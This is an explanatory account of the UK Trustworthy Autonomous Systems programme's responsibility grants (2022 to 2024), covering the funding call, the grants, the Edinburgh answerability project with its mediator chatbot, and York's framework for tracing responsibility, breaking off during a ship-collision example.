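# The responsibility projects of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, 2022 to 2024

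## The 2021 call, its rules and the grants it made

The responsibility projects of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme were a small group of British university projects that studied who is responsible when an autonomous system decides, fails or does harm. They started in January 2022 and ran into 2024. An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, reasons and acts with little or no direct human control, such as a self-driving car or software that approves loans. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that contains the country's seven research councils, funded the projects. In February 2021 UKRI opened a competition, the Responsibility call, with up to £3 million for at most four grants.

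Teams led from Edinburgh, York and Oxford won grants, and a joint Manchester and Leeds team very probably did too. The Edinburgh team worked on making systems answerable to the people they affect, and the York team on a method for tracing who is responsible for what. The Oxford team focused on systems that keep changing after release. The Manchester and Leeds team wanted an account of responsibility precise enough to program into a machine and then verify.

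### The responsibility gap

Suppose a hospital installs a program that recommends drug doses and keeps adjusting its own rules as it processes more patients' records. After a year, it recommends a dose that injures a patient. Everyone who might be blamed has a reasonable excuse. The doctor followed a tool with a good record and could not see what had changed in it. The developers never wrote the rule that produced the dose and could not have predicted it. The hospital's managers bought a product that had passed its checks.

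Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an autonomous system causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn. His premise is that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had control over it, which requires that they could know how it would behave and could act on that knowledge. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it does and is responsible for defects, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over responsibility for its use. A learning machine's behaviour comes to depend on what it has learned in operation, so the manufacturer loses control of it and the operator does not gain any. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that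 the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

The argument depends heavily on the control condition and is open to challenge there. A company that releases a machine knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour has full control over the decision to release it. The law also sometimes makes people pay for harm they could not have foreseen. So the gap looks wider for moral blame than for compensation.

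The University of Edinburgh, in *Project to build trust in autonomous machines*, described the responsibility gap as the problem that arises when a machine or software agent cannot bear responsibility for its actions and their outcomes. This is looser than Matthias's definition. A hammer cannot bear responsibility either, but it leaves no gap because the person swinging it can. A gap arises only when the machine cannot answer for the harm and people lacked the control that would normally make them answer for it.

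How wide the gap is also depends on what "responsible" means. Zoë Porter, an ethicist on the York project, distinguished four senses when the University of York announced the grant in *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities*:

- Causal responsibility is having brought something about, as the program's recommendation helped bring about the injury.
- Role responsibility is a duty attached to a position, such as a doctor's duty to check a prescription.
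- Legal responsibility is being liable in law, which can fall on the maker of a defective product even if the maker was careful.
- Moral responsibility is being open to praise or blame.

A person or thing is often responsible in one of these senses but not another. The dosing program is causally responsible for the injury but can't be blamed for it, and a hospital may owe compensation even when nobody on its staff did wrong. Porter thought a complete answer has to cover all four senses and how they relate.

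### The TAS programme and its missing node

The Responsibility call was a late addition to the TAS programme. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's seven research councils, led the programme for UKRI after researchers proposed it through EPSRC's "Big Ideas" process. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme* page gives the programme's cost as £33.7 million. Press releases round this down to £33 million, and *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), by the consultancy Technopolis, gives £33.9 million. All of the money came from the Strategic Priorities Fund, an £831 million investment in 34 programmes, according to UKRI's *Strategic Priorities Fund*. UKRI set up the fund partly to increase research across disciplines and partly to tie research more closely to government priorities, and the rules of the Responsibility call clearly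 reflect both aims.

The programme had a central hub and a set of research centres, which UKRI called nodes. Each node was to study in depth one property that a trustworthy system should have. King's College London, in *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*, put the hub's budget at £11.7 million, including £4 million for pump-priming, or small grants to start new projects.

Responsibility was to be one of those properties. In January 2020 EPSRC's *Research Community Update* (2020) invited bids for seven nodes, on trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality, verifiability, and governance and regulation. The budget was up to £20.5 million, or about £3 million a node over 42 months, according to the University of Cambridge's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* (2019). The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *EFI to fund PhD studentship for £3.2m project on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* still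 listed all seven after Edinburgh had won the node on governance and regulation. But UKRI launched only six, and none was on responsibility. Bristol took functionality, Edinburgh governance and regulation, York resilience, Heriot-Watt trust, Leicester verifiability and Lancaster security.

UKRI gave no reason for this when it announced the six, or when it opened the Responsibility call the following February. The £3 million on offer in 2021 is about what a single node was to receive, so UKRI may have split the missing node's money into smaller, shorter grants. But UKRI didn't link the call to the missing node in either announcement, and the similar sums could be a coincidence.

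According to UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment*, staff prepared the call by consulting a range of stakeholders and then taking advice from the programme's Strategic Advisory Board. The form is dated 14 January 2020, but the year is probably a slip for 2021, since it mentions webinars held on 20 November 2019 and 2020. The printed date would mean that UKRI was planning the call while bids for a responsibility node were still open.

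The subject remained part of the programme in the meantime. Shannon Vallor, the Edinburgh philosopher who later led one of the responsibility projects, was a co-investigator on the governance node. The Edinburgh Futures Institute described Vallor's part in the node as a framework to integrate the moral, legal, professional and organisational responsibilities involved in governing autonomous systems, along with those of developers.

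### What UKRI wanted

UKRI wanted the research to enable designers to build ethical and lawful autonomous systems, and to enable people to trace responsibility for the systems' "decisions, failures, and overall impact". It asked for "new design methodologies, models and techniques" that help to identify who is responsible, and steered applicants away from the more general approach of responsible research and innovation.

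Responsible research and innovation is the practice of thinking ahead about a technology's effects, consulting the people it may affect, and changing course in response to what they say. A team building a delivery robot, for example, could hold public meetings, redesign the robot after hearing from wheelchair users, and publish everything it learned. This would improve the robot, but it would not settle who must answer when the robot knocks somebody over, and UKRI wanted methods for questions like this. Reviewers had to check that applicants had distinguished such questions from responsible research and innovation. This check came under "fit to call", which UKRI ranked among its most important criteria. Applicants also had to show that their approach was specific to autonomous systems.

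UKRI's suggested topics, which it said were only illustrations, were wider than this demand. One was accountability, for instance through transparency and audits. Another was the different dimensions of responsibility, with a list resembling Porter's that included role, moral, causal (misprinted as "casual"), liability, and civil and criminal. A third was what individuals and society think about responsibility for autonomous systems, and how that relates to trust. UKRI also suggested work on privacy, fairness and reducing bias, which have little to do with identifying who is responsible for what.

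More fundamentally, the wording was ambiguous about whose responsibility it meant. In one place UKRI described responsibility "as a property for autonomous systems", on the model of the nodes, where resilience or security is a property of the machine. Elsewhere it asked what responsibility means for a system "and its makers and operators". How to build a machine that handles responsibilities well is a different question from which people must answer for a machine, and a good answer to one may not help with the other. UKRI left the choice to the applicants, and the projects it funded covered both questions between them.

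### How the competition worked

EPSRC ran the call with the Economic and Social Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. The call opened on 10 February 2021 and closed at 16:00 on 13 May (UKRI, 2021). Universities, public research institutes and NHS bodies with research capacity could apply. UKRI named twelve fields it hoped to hear from. Only computer science and engineering were technical, and the rest included law, philosophy, psychology, sociology and politics.

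The £3 million was "at 80% full economic cost". Full economic cost is the whole cost of a project to the university, including salaries and overheads such as buildings and administration. UKRI pays 80% and the university finds the rest, so £3 million would support research costing £3.75 million. Individual awards were to be between £400,000 and £700,000. UKRI would not pay for any piece of equipment worth more than £10,000.

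Each team submitted a case of up to nine pages: two on its track record, six on the research and one on how it would work with the rest of the TAS programme and with users of the research. EPSRC then sent the proposals to specialists for written peer review. Proposals without enough support at this stage were rejected, with no right of reply. The other teams could respond to the reviewers' comments before a panel interviewed the lead researcher and up to two colleagues. The panel then ranked the proposals on all the evidence, including the reviews and replies.

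Research quality and fit to the call counted most. National importance and the strength of the team came next, followed by management, resources and plans for engaging with outsiders. National importance depended partly on whether the work met needs that the existing TAS programme had not.

UKRI set strict conditions on the grants, which it attributed to the nature of the funding stream. Every grant had to start on 1 January 2022 and last 30 months, so all were due to end on 30 June 2024. UKRI allowed no late starts or extensions, apart from exceptional circumstances in line with the Equality Act 2010, and universities had to cover any overspend. Teams agreed a spending profile at the start and had to notify UKRI immediately if they deviated from it by more than 5% of the year's total. They also had to report on progress twice a year, include the programme's name in the project title and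 put its branding on everything they published. The rule on names and branding matters for counting the projects.

### The grants

Universities announced the grants separately and calculated the amounts differently. A dash in the table means that the information is missing from their announcements and project pages.

| Project | Universities | EPSRC reference | Amount | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
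| Making Systems Answer | Edinburgh (lead: Shannon Vallor) | – | £699,602 in the university's records; "over £559,000" in its announcement | 1 January 2022 to 31 October 2024 |
| Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) | York (lead: Ibrahim Habli) | EP/W011239/1 | £700,000 | 30 months from the fixed start |
| Responsible AI for Long-term Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (RAILS) | Oxford (lead: Lars Kunze), with Leeds, York and University College London | – | – | Start fixed by the call |
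| Computational Agent Responsibility (probable) | Manchester and Leeds | – | £284,918 for Leeds; Manchester's share – | 31 January 2022 to 30 June 2024 (Leeds) |

The two Edinburgh figures are probably consistent. The University of Edinburgh's research records list three lines of UKRI funding for *Making Systems Answer*, of £145,971, £257,661 and £295,970. They add up to £699,602, and 80% of that is £559,682, which matches the description "over £559,000". The larger figure is therefore very likely the full economic cost and the smaller one the part that UKRI paid, though this is an inference from how closely the numbers agree.

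York's £700,000 is also the maximum, so it too may be a full cost, with UKRI paying about £560,000, though York did not say whether it was. If the whole £400,000 to £700,000 range referred to full costs, four grants at the maximum would have cost UKRI £2.24 million, well below the £3 million it had set aside.

Only York's reference number appears in the table, because the university published it on the project's page. York's investigators came from computer science, philosophy and law, and their partners included the NHS, the vehicle engineering firm HORIBA MIRA and the self-driving car company Wayve. Edinburgh's team also included philosophers and computer scientists, and worked with the Scottish Government's Digital Directorate, the NHS AI Lab and the software company SAS.

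The University of Edinburgh announced in *Philosophy professor awarded EPSRC UKRI grant* that its project would run for 30 months from January 2022, to the end of June 2024. The research records give its end date as 31 October, four months later. UKRI's rules allowed extensions only in exceptional circumstances, and the records give no reason for the later date.

Sources differ on whether the call funded three projects or four, but four is the better figure. The *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*, a joint declaration from July 2023 published by RAi UK, refers in its introduction to "the four Responsibility project teams" and to a meeting that all four attended. The teams wrote the declaration themselves and were in a position to count their own number. However, when Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute announced RAILS in *Funding received for long-term autonomous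 systems project*, it called the project "one of three" funded under the call. The programme's podcast also suggests three, since Sean Riley, the host of *AI & Taking Responsibility*, had Kunze, Vallor and Habli as guests for an episode on the responsibility projects and nobody from a fourth team.

Computational Agent Responsibility is very probably the fourth. The University of Manchester's *Computational Agent Responsibility* page states that EPSRC funded it, and its aim, a framework for the responsibility of autonomous systems, matches the subject of the call. The project combined philosophy and computer science, as UKRI wanted. The University of Leeds, in *Computational Agent Responsibility*, gives its end date as 30 June 2024, which is when a 30-month grant from the fixed start would expire. The team's workshop, *Formalising Responsibility*, also credited UKRI with the funding.

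Two details fit less well with the project having been funded through the call. Leeds gives its start date as 31 January 2022, thirty days after the fixed start date UKRI had set, though a university's records may show when its own share began. Neither the Manchester nor the Leeds page mentions the TAS programme, although UKRI required grant holders to display its name. But it is more likely that the universities left out the name than that EPSRC made a second, unconnected grant on the same subject, ending on the same day.

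### The Edinburgh Declaration and what followed

The four teams met in Edinburgh on 10 July 2023, a little over halfway through their grants, to compare preliminary findings and look for common ground. Their fields ranged from robotics and computer science to philosophy, law and the social sciences, so agreement was not certain. The meeting produced the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. Its signatories offered it as the start of a wider conversation about what matters most in talk of "responsible AI", and promised an expanded version with concrete examples. RAi UK attached a note that the declaration does not necessarily represent the views of the wider TAS programme, its partners or the universities. In March 2024 the Edinburgh Futures Institute held a public discussion on the same theme, "Who is Responsible for Responsible AI?" (*Technomoral Conversations*, 2024).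 Vallor chaired it, and the speakers included Jack Stilgoe of the RAILS team.

Separately from the TAS grants, UKRI awarded £30.7 million to Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a national consortium led by the University of Southampton. The TAS team published a brochure on the programme's impact in February 2024, before the responsibility grants had ended. The official evaluation, by Technopolis, covers TAS as part of the whole Strategic Priorities Fund. In its summary, Technopolis credits TAS with one use in policy, saying that information from the programme helped to shape the Department for Transport's 2025 Transport AI Action Plan.

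## Edinburgh: answerability as a way to close responsibility gaps

The Edinburgh project began from the idea that people can owe an answer for a harm even when they are not to blame for it. If so, an injured person may still have someone to turn to when there is a responsibility gap. The team called its approach "dialogical design" in the subtitle of *Making Systems Answer*. The term means building a system so that the people it affects can talk to it and to those who run it.

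Shannon Vallor led a team of seven. She and Tillmann Vierkant are philosophers. Michael Rovatsos, Nadin Kokciyan and Dilara Keküllüoğlu are computer scientists, and Nayha Sethi and Louise Hatherall did the legal and social research. In May 2023 Vallor told Riley that the work had three parts: a philosophical account of responsibility gaps, research on the answers people need, and software to help organisations give those answers. The team studied health, finance and government.

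### What counts as an answer

Answerability is responsibility understood as owing answers to the people affected by one's actions or those of one's system. The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers to help make autonomous systems more responsible* (2021) described it as richer than either explainability in computing or accountability in law. Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan. A tool that explains the model's output might show that her existing debts lowered her score the most. That is useful, but she may also want to know whether anyone checked that the debts were hers, who can reverse the decision, and what the bank will do about the flat she lost while waiting.

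The team's project poster, *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability* (Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, 2023), counts explanations, justifications, excuses, apologies, promises, reforms, penalties and restitution as answers. Other philosophers use "answerability" more narrowly, for a duty to give one's reasons. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) preferred the wide sense, which they took from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. In one of their examples, a passing driver scrapes a borrowed car while it is safely parked. The borrower did nothing wrong, but still owes the owner an account of what happened and perhaps help with the police report.

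Vallor said on the podcast that software alone cannot be answerable. The "systems" in the project's title include the people and organisations that build and run the software, and they have the duty to answer.

### The argument for a vulnerability gap

Vallor and Vierkant's article supplied the philosophical part of the project. They criticise Matthias's view that responsibility gaps arise from a lack of knowledge and control.

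Vallor and Vierkant reply that people often lack knowledge and control of their own behaviour too. Psychologists have found that hunger, tiredness, stereotypes and cues in the surroundings affect our choices without our noticing. In one experiment they mention, national flags displayed too briefly for participants to notice led them to vote for more central parties. In another, words associated with helping others increased donations from socially minded participants. When someone asks us why we did something, we may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with it. Yet we still hold one another responsible, so Vallor and Vierkant conclude that missing knowledge and control are a "red herring" in explaining what is special about autonomous systems.

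The practice of holding people responsible might therefore be unfair. Vallor and Vierkant defend it with the agency cultivation view, developed by Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer among others. On this view, being responsible is a skill that people acquire and keep up with the help of others' reactions. Vallor and Vierkant compare it to mountain biking and contrast it with lactose intolerance, which a person has without practice. When a victim is angry and the person who caused the harm feels ashamed, that person learns to take more care. Blame is therefore largely meant to improve future conduct, and it can do so even if the person lacked full knowledge or control at the time.

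But the process works only if other people's reactions can affect the person who caused the harm. A machine feels no shame and has no reputation or friendships to lose. The people behind it could feel shame, but the work is usually divided among so many of them that none has to face the person who was hurt. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap, in which people are exposed to a system's power but nobody in the system is exposed to their reactions.

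Vallor and Vierkant illustrate this with two misdiagnoses that each leave a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a doctor makes the mistake and cannot say why, even in hindsight. The doctor and the patient both know who must answer for it, and the patient's distress may lead the doctor to consult colleagues more often. In the second, the patient uploads test results and an autonomous system returns the wrong diagnosis. A medical professional, working in a team with engineers and data scientists, occasionally checks samples of the system's results. No one on the team has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them, if any, owes the patient an answer. Vallor and Vierkant then change the second case so that one doctor invented, built and deployed the system alone. This doctor may understand the faulty diagnosis no better than the team did, but clearly has to answer for it.

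Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that vulnerability gaps are older than AI and are familiar from corporations and bureaucracies. They think AI makes the gaps worse by breaking up tasks that one person used to carry out from start to finish. Their example is an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. Ten years ago the agent could ring the operations department and argue the passenger's case. Now software rebooks the flight and reroutes the luggage, and the agent can do little more than read out what is on the screen. The passenger knows it would be unfair to be angry with the agent but has nobody else to be angry with.

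### Does the argument work?

The psychological evidence gives Vallor and Vierkant less support than they need. They concede that researchers still dispute whether the experiments on unnoticed influences can be reproduced, and how much such influences matter outside the laboratory. Even if the findings hold, they show only that our knowledge and control are patchy, not that we have none. A tired doctor can still order another test, but a doctor who relies on a program that keeps changing its own rules may have no comparable way of checking it. Vallor and Vierkant accept that autonomous systems can make problems of knowledge and control worse, so part of Matthias's worry remains.

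Their cases also don't separate vulnerability from control. The doctor who worked alone to build the diagnostic system is more exposed to the patient than the members of the team were, but also had much more control over the design and the decision to use it. Either difference could explain why this doctor must answer. The airline case is a bigger problem for their thesis. The desk agent is exposed to the passenger's anger, face to face, but this helps nobody because the agent has no control over the system and can't fix anything. A more defensible version of the thesis would be that somebody must be both exposed to the injured person and able to change what the system does.

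As a remedy, Vallor and Vierkant support new ways of making the people behind autonomous systems answerable, and perhaps of letting the machines give limited answers of their own. They reject the idea, which they attribute to Dane Gogoshin, that a machine counts as responsible once it reliably follows moral norms. Engineers can steer a machine towards better behaviour, but the machine does not understand why that behaviour is better. They also doubt that it is enough for a company to develop a responsible character as a group, because its staff could still be as helpless as the desk agent, able to offer only a sincere apology.

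The wide notion of answerability helps with the original gap, since people can apologise, pay compensation and change their methods without having been at fault. It does much less for the vulnerability gap, because a company can send a full explanation and a cheque without anyone there feeling any discomfort. Vallor and Vierkant admit that their diagnosis is more complete than their solution. Their argument seems to point towards giving a particular person both the duty to face those harmed and the authority to act on their complaints, but they do not spell out such an arrangement.

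### Whether there is a gap to close

Some philosophers think the search for a remedy is misconceived. Constantinescu (2025), in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, names Daniel Tigard, Peter Königs, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp among those who have challenged or denied the existence of responsibility gaps. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for the harm to a human being, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either, then the demand that somebody be responsible was mistaken, so there is still no gap.

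Vallor and Vierkant agree with much of this. Like Tigard, they think people already cope with harm from agents that are not responsible, such as dogs that bite, and can insist that things go better in future. They disagree with him about how easily these habits will carry over to autonomous systems, and their position allows a reply to both halves of the dilemma. Tracing responsibility to a person achieves little if that person is the desk agent. If there is nobody to blame, the disabled patient has still lost something, because nobody will hear the complaint and be changed by it. Tigard could accept all this and call it a problem of bad organisation. The disagreement would then be partly about words, since the vulnerability gap does not require blame that nobody can bear.

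Danaher accepts that the gaps exist and argues that some of them are welcome. Some choices are tragic, meaning that whatever we do leaves a real obligation unmet. Doctors faced such choices early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. Danaher says we can cope by persuading ourselves that the choice was not tragic, handing it to somebody else, or making it and living with the consequences. Handing the choice to another person only moves the burden, while handing it to a machine may reduce it, but only if we accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result. Danaher limits the claim to some cases and adds that some autonomous systems make tragic choices harder.

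The Edinburgh position is partly compatible with Danaher's. A hospital could let a program allocate ventilators, so that no doctor has to choose who dies, and still have a member of staff explain the decision to the family and answer for the hospital's use of the program. On the wide view of answerability, this person need not be to blame for anything. But Vallor and Vierkant also want whoever answers to be open to the family's grief and anger, which brings back some of the distress Danaher hopes to spare people. The two views therefore conflict over tragic choices, and which is better depends on whether the family's need for a human response outweighs the relief to the staff.

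### What people wanted answers about

Hatherall and Sethi's research tested these ideas against what people in the three sectors said they needed. According to the 2023 poster, the team held 12 preliminary conversations, four in each sector, and then 13 interviews (five in health, three in finance and five in government). The participants included clinicians, data scientists, policy advisers and chief executives. The team then ran four focus groups of eight people, one for each sector and one for the public. It also planned four workshops on which kinds of answer to build into the design and regulation of autonomous systems.

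Hatherall and colleagues called their first findings tentative. People wanted practical answers about how a system worked, reasons for what it did, and what the team called relational answers, about who else relied on it. Relational answers mattered more in health, where patients might ask whether their own doctor used the system often. People would accept answers from a machine when little was at stake, provided the answers were accurate, concise and open to follow-up questions. Organisations recognised that giving answers was important, but they based their ideas about which answers people wanted on experience that didn't involve autonomous systems.

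Members of the public and professionals in the focus groups also disagreed over what counts as harm when an organisation uses an autonomous system. This is a practical problem for answerability, because an organisation that answers only for what its own staff regard as harm will turn away people who think they have a serious complaint. Regulation offers little help so far because it is unclear what UK regulators expect. Answerability was also more useful in some contexts than in others. People often wanted to know what a system would do in future and how the organisation's values had shaped it, which an explanation of a single past decision would not tell them.

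With only eight people in the public group and three interviews in finance, the research cannot show how common these views are. It is better evidence of the range of answers people may want. Hatherall (2024), in *Regulation of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, also used the research to question the assumption in earlier studies that people will always trust a system more if it is more transparent.

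### The mediator agent

The computer scientists turned the idea of answerability into a design for a chatbot. Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues (2023), in *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems*, proposed a "mediator agent" that an organisation would run to deal with people harmed by its automated decisions. They based their example on a real patient, Kathryn, who has endometriosis, a painful chronic condition. During a hospital stay, a member of staff told her that she would get no more opioid painkillers, and gave no reason. The hospital was using a program that scores patients' risk of addiction, and the program had counted prescriptions for her sick dogs as hers. The hospital had bought the program from a company that received data from the state, pharmacies and other healthcare providers, so it was hard to tell who owed her an answer.

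The conversation with the mediator has up to three stages, and a refused loan shows how they would work:

1. **Explanation.** The applicant asks why the bank refused her, and the chatbot replies that her credit record contains an unpaid debt. She objects that the debt belongs to a previous tenant at her address. If the chatbot lacks an answer, it passes the question to the bank, using a list of roles and staff that the bank has supplied.
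2. **Action update.** She asks the bank to reconsider. Staff check the debt, find that she is right and approve the loan, and the chatbot explains the new decision. The bank can decline to change a decision if it considers this too costly, and sometimes a change would come too late to help. The conversation then moves on to a remedy.
3. **Remedy.** If she lost a flat because of the delay, she can ask for compensation, a promise to correct the way the bank matches debts to addresses, or both. She can accept or reject what the bank offers, and a rejection brings in a member of staff.

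She can ask for a human at any stage. The chatbot passes messages between her and the bank, but she and the bank's representatives decide whether to change the decision. This part of the design is closest to Vallor and Vierkant's argument, because it could put an injured person in touch with somebody able to act. That depends on whom the bank puts on the list. If the bank lists junior staff with no authority over lending, the applicant will end up with the equivalent of the airline desk agent. The chatbot is a mediator only in the sense that it carries messages, since it operates on the bank's behalf and uses information the bank supplies. The design includes no independent body to settle a dispute.

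European data protection law already gives people some of what the mediator would provide. Keküllüoğlu and colleagues point to Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and to Article 22, which in some circumstances lets them contest a decision and ask for human intervention. The mediator could make these rights easier to use, and it would also offer a remedy. But it would help only people who know that a program made or shaped the decision. In the worked example, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues assume that the hospital and Kathryn have already established this.

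The team built a prototype with Rasa, an open-source library for making chatbots. Programmers write sample phrases for each kind of request and link them to a response. In the team's example, Kathryn types that the information is wrong, and the chatbot connects her to a member of staff. The hospital confirms the mistake and restarts her treatment, and she accepts its offer of a remedy. The demonstration was scripted, and *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems*, a six-page workshop paper, reported no test with users. The team planned to simulate conversations with different kinds of user and harm, and to hold workshops with companies and developers.

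Keküllüoğlu, Niu and colleagues later studied people's trust in organisations that use mediator agents, and what people expect from the agents, in *Understanding user trust and expectations in answerable sociotechnical systems* (2025). Explaining decisions and offering remedies through a mediator did not affect how much people trusted the organisation.

This result is disappointing for a project that hoped to build trust by making systems answerable. The mediator could still be useful, since Kathryn could get her painkillers back without trusting the hospital any more than before. Vallor and Vierkant's argument may help explain the result. They hold that trust grows out of exchanges in which both sides have something to lose, and a chatbot has nothing to lose when it offers an explanation and compensation. If they are right, a tool that quickly connected people with staff who had the power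 to help might build more trust, but the team has not published a comparison of the two approaches.

### The handbook

When the University of Edinburgh announced the project in 2021, it promised guidance for practitioners on making autonomous systems more answerable in health, public services and finance. All seven members of the team wrote the guidance, which appeared in 2025 as *Making Systems Answer: A Practitioner's Handbook for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. The university reports that the team would like its work to encourage more responsible uses of AI in industry and government, but acknowledges that ideas from the humanities and social sciences can be hard to bring into everyday use on a large scale. The university does not name any organisation that has used the handbook.

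## York: tracing who is responsible for what

People can demand an answer for a harm only if they know whom to ask. The York project, AR-TAS, tried to work out which of the many people and companies behind an autonomous system are responsible for what, ideally before any harm occurs.

Ibrahim Habli, a specialist in safety-critical systems, led the project. According to the University of York's *Project team* page, the other investigators were the software engineer John McDermid, the philosophers Paul Noordhof and Annette Zimmermann, the lawyer Phillip Morgan, Zoë Porter, and Philippa Ryan, who had worked on software safety in the nuclear, defence and medical industries.

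The team promised a method for tracing and allocating responsibility over a system's whole life. The University of York's *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project* page defines tracing as following a system's decision back, as far as possible, to the decisions of designers, engineers, operators or users. It defines allocating as giving people their roles and settling beforehand, for each possible outcome, who would bear the legal liability and who the moral responsibility. The main output was to be a "responsibility assurance case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the tracing and allocation "has been addressed, is sufficient and is complete", in the words of the university's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* page.

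### How an assurance case works

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property, usually safety. The UK offshore industry formally adopted such cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, according to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022).

The main claim comes first, for example that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe in a particular city centre. A strategy then explains how a set of smaller claims would support it. Engineers keep dividing these claims until each rests on a piece of evidence, such as a test result. They often draw the argument as a tree, using a notation that researchers at York developed in the 1990s. The evidence gives good reasons to believe the main claim but does not prove it.

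For the hospital dosing program described earlier, a responsibility assurance case might claim that a suitable person is responsible for every task on which patients' safety depends. Its strategy might be to go through the tasks in order, from collecting the training data to checking each dose. One smaller claim would be that ward doctors check the doses, and the evidence might include their training records and figures showing they have time to do so. If the hospital then halved the number of doctors, that evidence would no longer hold. A good case lists in advance the changes that would require a review, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends.

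Habli told Riley that nobody can prove an allocation of responsibility, just as nobody can prove that a system is safe, so the team borrowed the assurance case, a way of arguing used in high-risk industries. Tests can show how often a brake fails but not whether a doctor deserves blame, so a responsibility assurance case needs an agreed account of what makes somebody responsible.

### Actors, occurrences and conditions

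*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and sets out what can fill each part of it.

An actor can be an individual human, an institution or an AI-based system. There are seven kinds of occurrence. Three are the decisions, actions and omissions of people and institutions. Another three are the equivalents for AI systems, which Porter and colleagues mark with an asterisk (decision\*, action\*, omission\*) so that nobody mistakes a machine's output for a human choice. The seventh is a consequence, such as a collision or an injury.

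The four senses of "responsible" come from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Porter and colleagues divide legal and moral responsibility further and give tests for each:

| Type of responsibility | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| Causal | The actor was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the occurrence |
| Role (tasks, moral duties, legal duties) | No strict conditions, but a good role is clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the actor's other duties |
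| Legal: criminal | The actor did the prohibited thing, with the required intention, recklessness or knowledge |
| Legal: civil (negligence) | The actor owed a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm was within the scope of the duty |
| Moral: attributability | The actor caused the occurrence, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences |
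| Moral: accountability | The occurrence is attributable to the actor, who also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care |

If someone drops a match on dry grass and a fire starts, the match, the grass and oxygen are together enough to start it, but the grass and oxygen alone are not. Under the causal test, dropping the match is therefore a cause. The dry grass is also a cause, and the test does not rank the two.

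A person can have one kind of moral responsibility without the other. If a surgeon takes a justified risk and the patient dies, it is fair to ask the surgeon for reasons, because the surgeon made the decision. But the surgeon deserves blame only if the decision fell below the standard that patients are entitled to expect.

Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for legal liability. This is right for negligence but not for all liability, because the law can make an employer pay for a wrong that an employee committed. In another article from the project, *What's my role?* (2024), Ryan, Porter and colleagues accept that somebody can be responsible in this way without having contributed to the harm.

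Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but cannot have duties, be liable or be morally responsible. The legal part of this claim rests on the fact that no legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons. The moral part depends on their view that an AI system is not a voluntary actor, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. Other philosophers point instead to AI's lack of sentience, consciousness or understanding. Voluntariness is a contestable criterion, since anyone who thinks that earlier causes also fully determine human choices will ask what the difference is. Porter and colleagues don't pursue this. For their purposes, the important result is that a company cannot pass its responsibility on to its software.

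They count institutions as moral agents, but only in the weak sense that an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members. On this view, if no single employee of a large company had enough knowledge and control to be morally responsible, it is hard to see how the company could be.

The sentence about A and O also does not mention the person who is owed an answer, the Edinburgh team's main concern. Porter and colleagues regard this person as implicit in duties such as the duty of care.

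### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues designed a graphical notation for the framework. An analyst draws a symbol for each actor and each occurrence and joins them with arrows labelled with the type of responsibility. Arrows can also link one occurrence to another to show that the first helped to cause the second. In the diagram of legal liability, a solid arrow marks a successful claim and a dashed arrow marks a possible one.

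They demonstrate the notation on an invented accident. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees that it is on course to hit a crewed ship. Before the operator can act, the connection fails and the cargo ship switches to autonomous control. Its cameras are caked in salt because nobody has maintained them properly, and it is raining heavily. The collision-avoidance software can't classify the other ship in time. The other ship's crew expect the cargo ship to follow the international rules for preventing collisions, and by the time they realise it will not turn, they cannot get out of the way. Several of them die.

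Porter and colleagues begin with causes and then add roles, legal liability and moral responsibility. The collision-avoidance system is a cause of the deaths, and it failed at its task. It cannot be legally or morally responsible because of the kind of thing it is, so the inquiry has to turn to people and institutions.

The remote operator sent no signal to change course, but this omission is not morally attributable to the operator because the connection was down, so the control condition was not met. The operator might still have been able to raise an alarm with the other crew. If so, and if failing to do so breached a moral duty, the operator could be morally responsible for the deaths. Separating the two omissions is useful because the operator could not have avoided the first but perhaps could have avoided the second.

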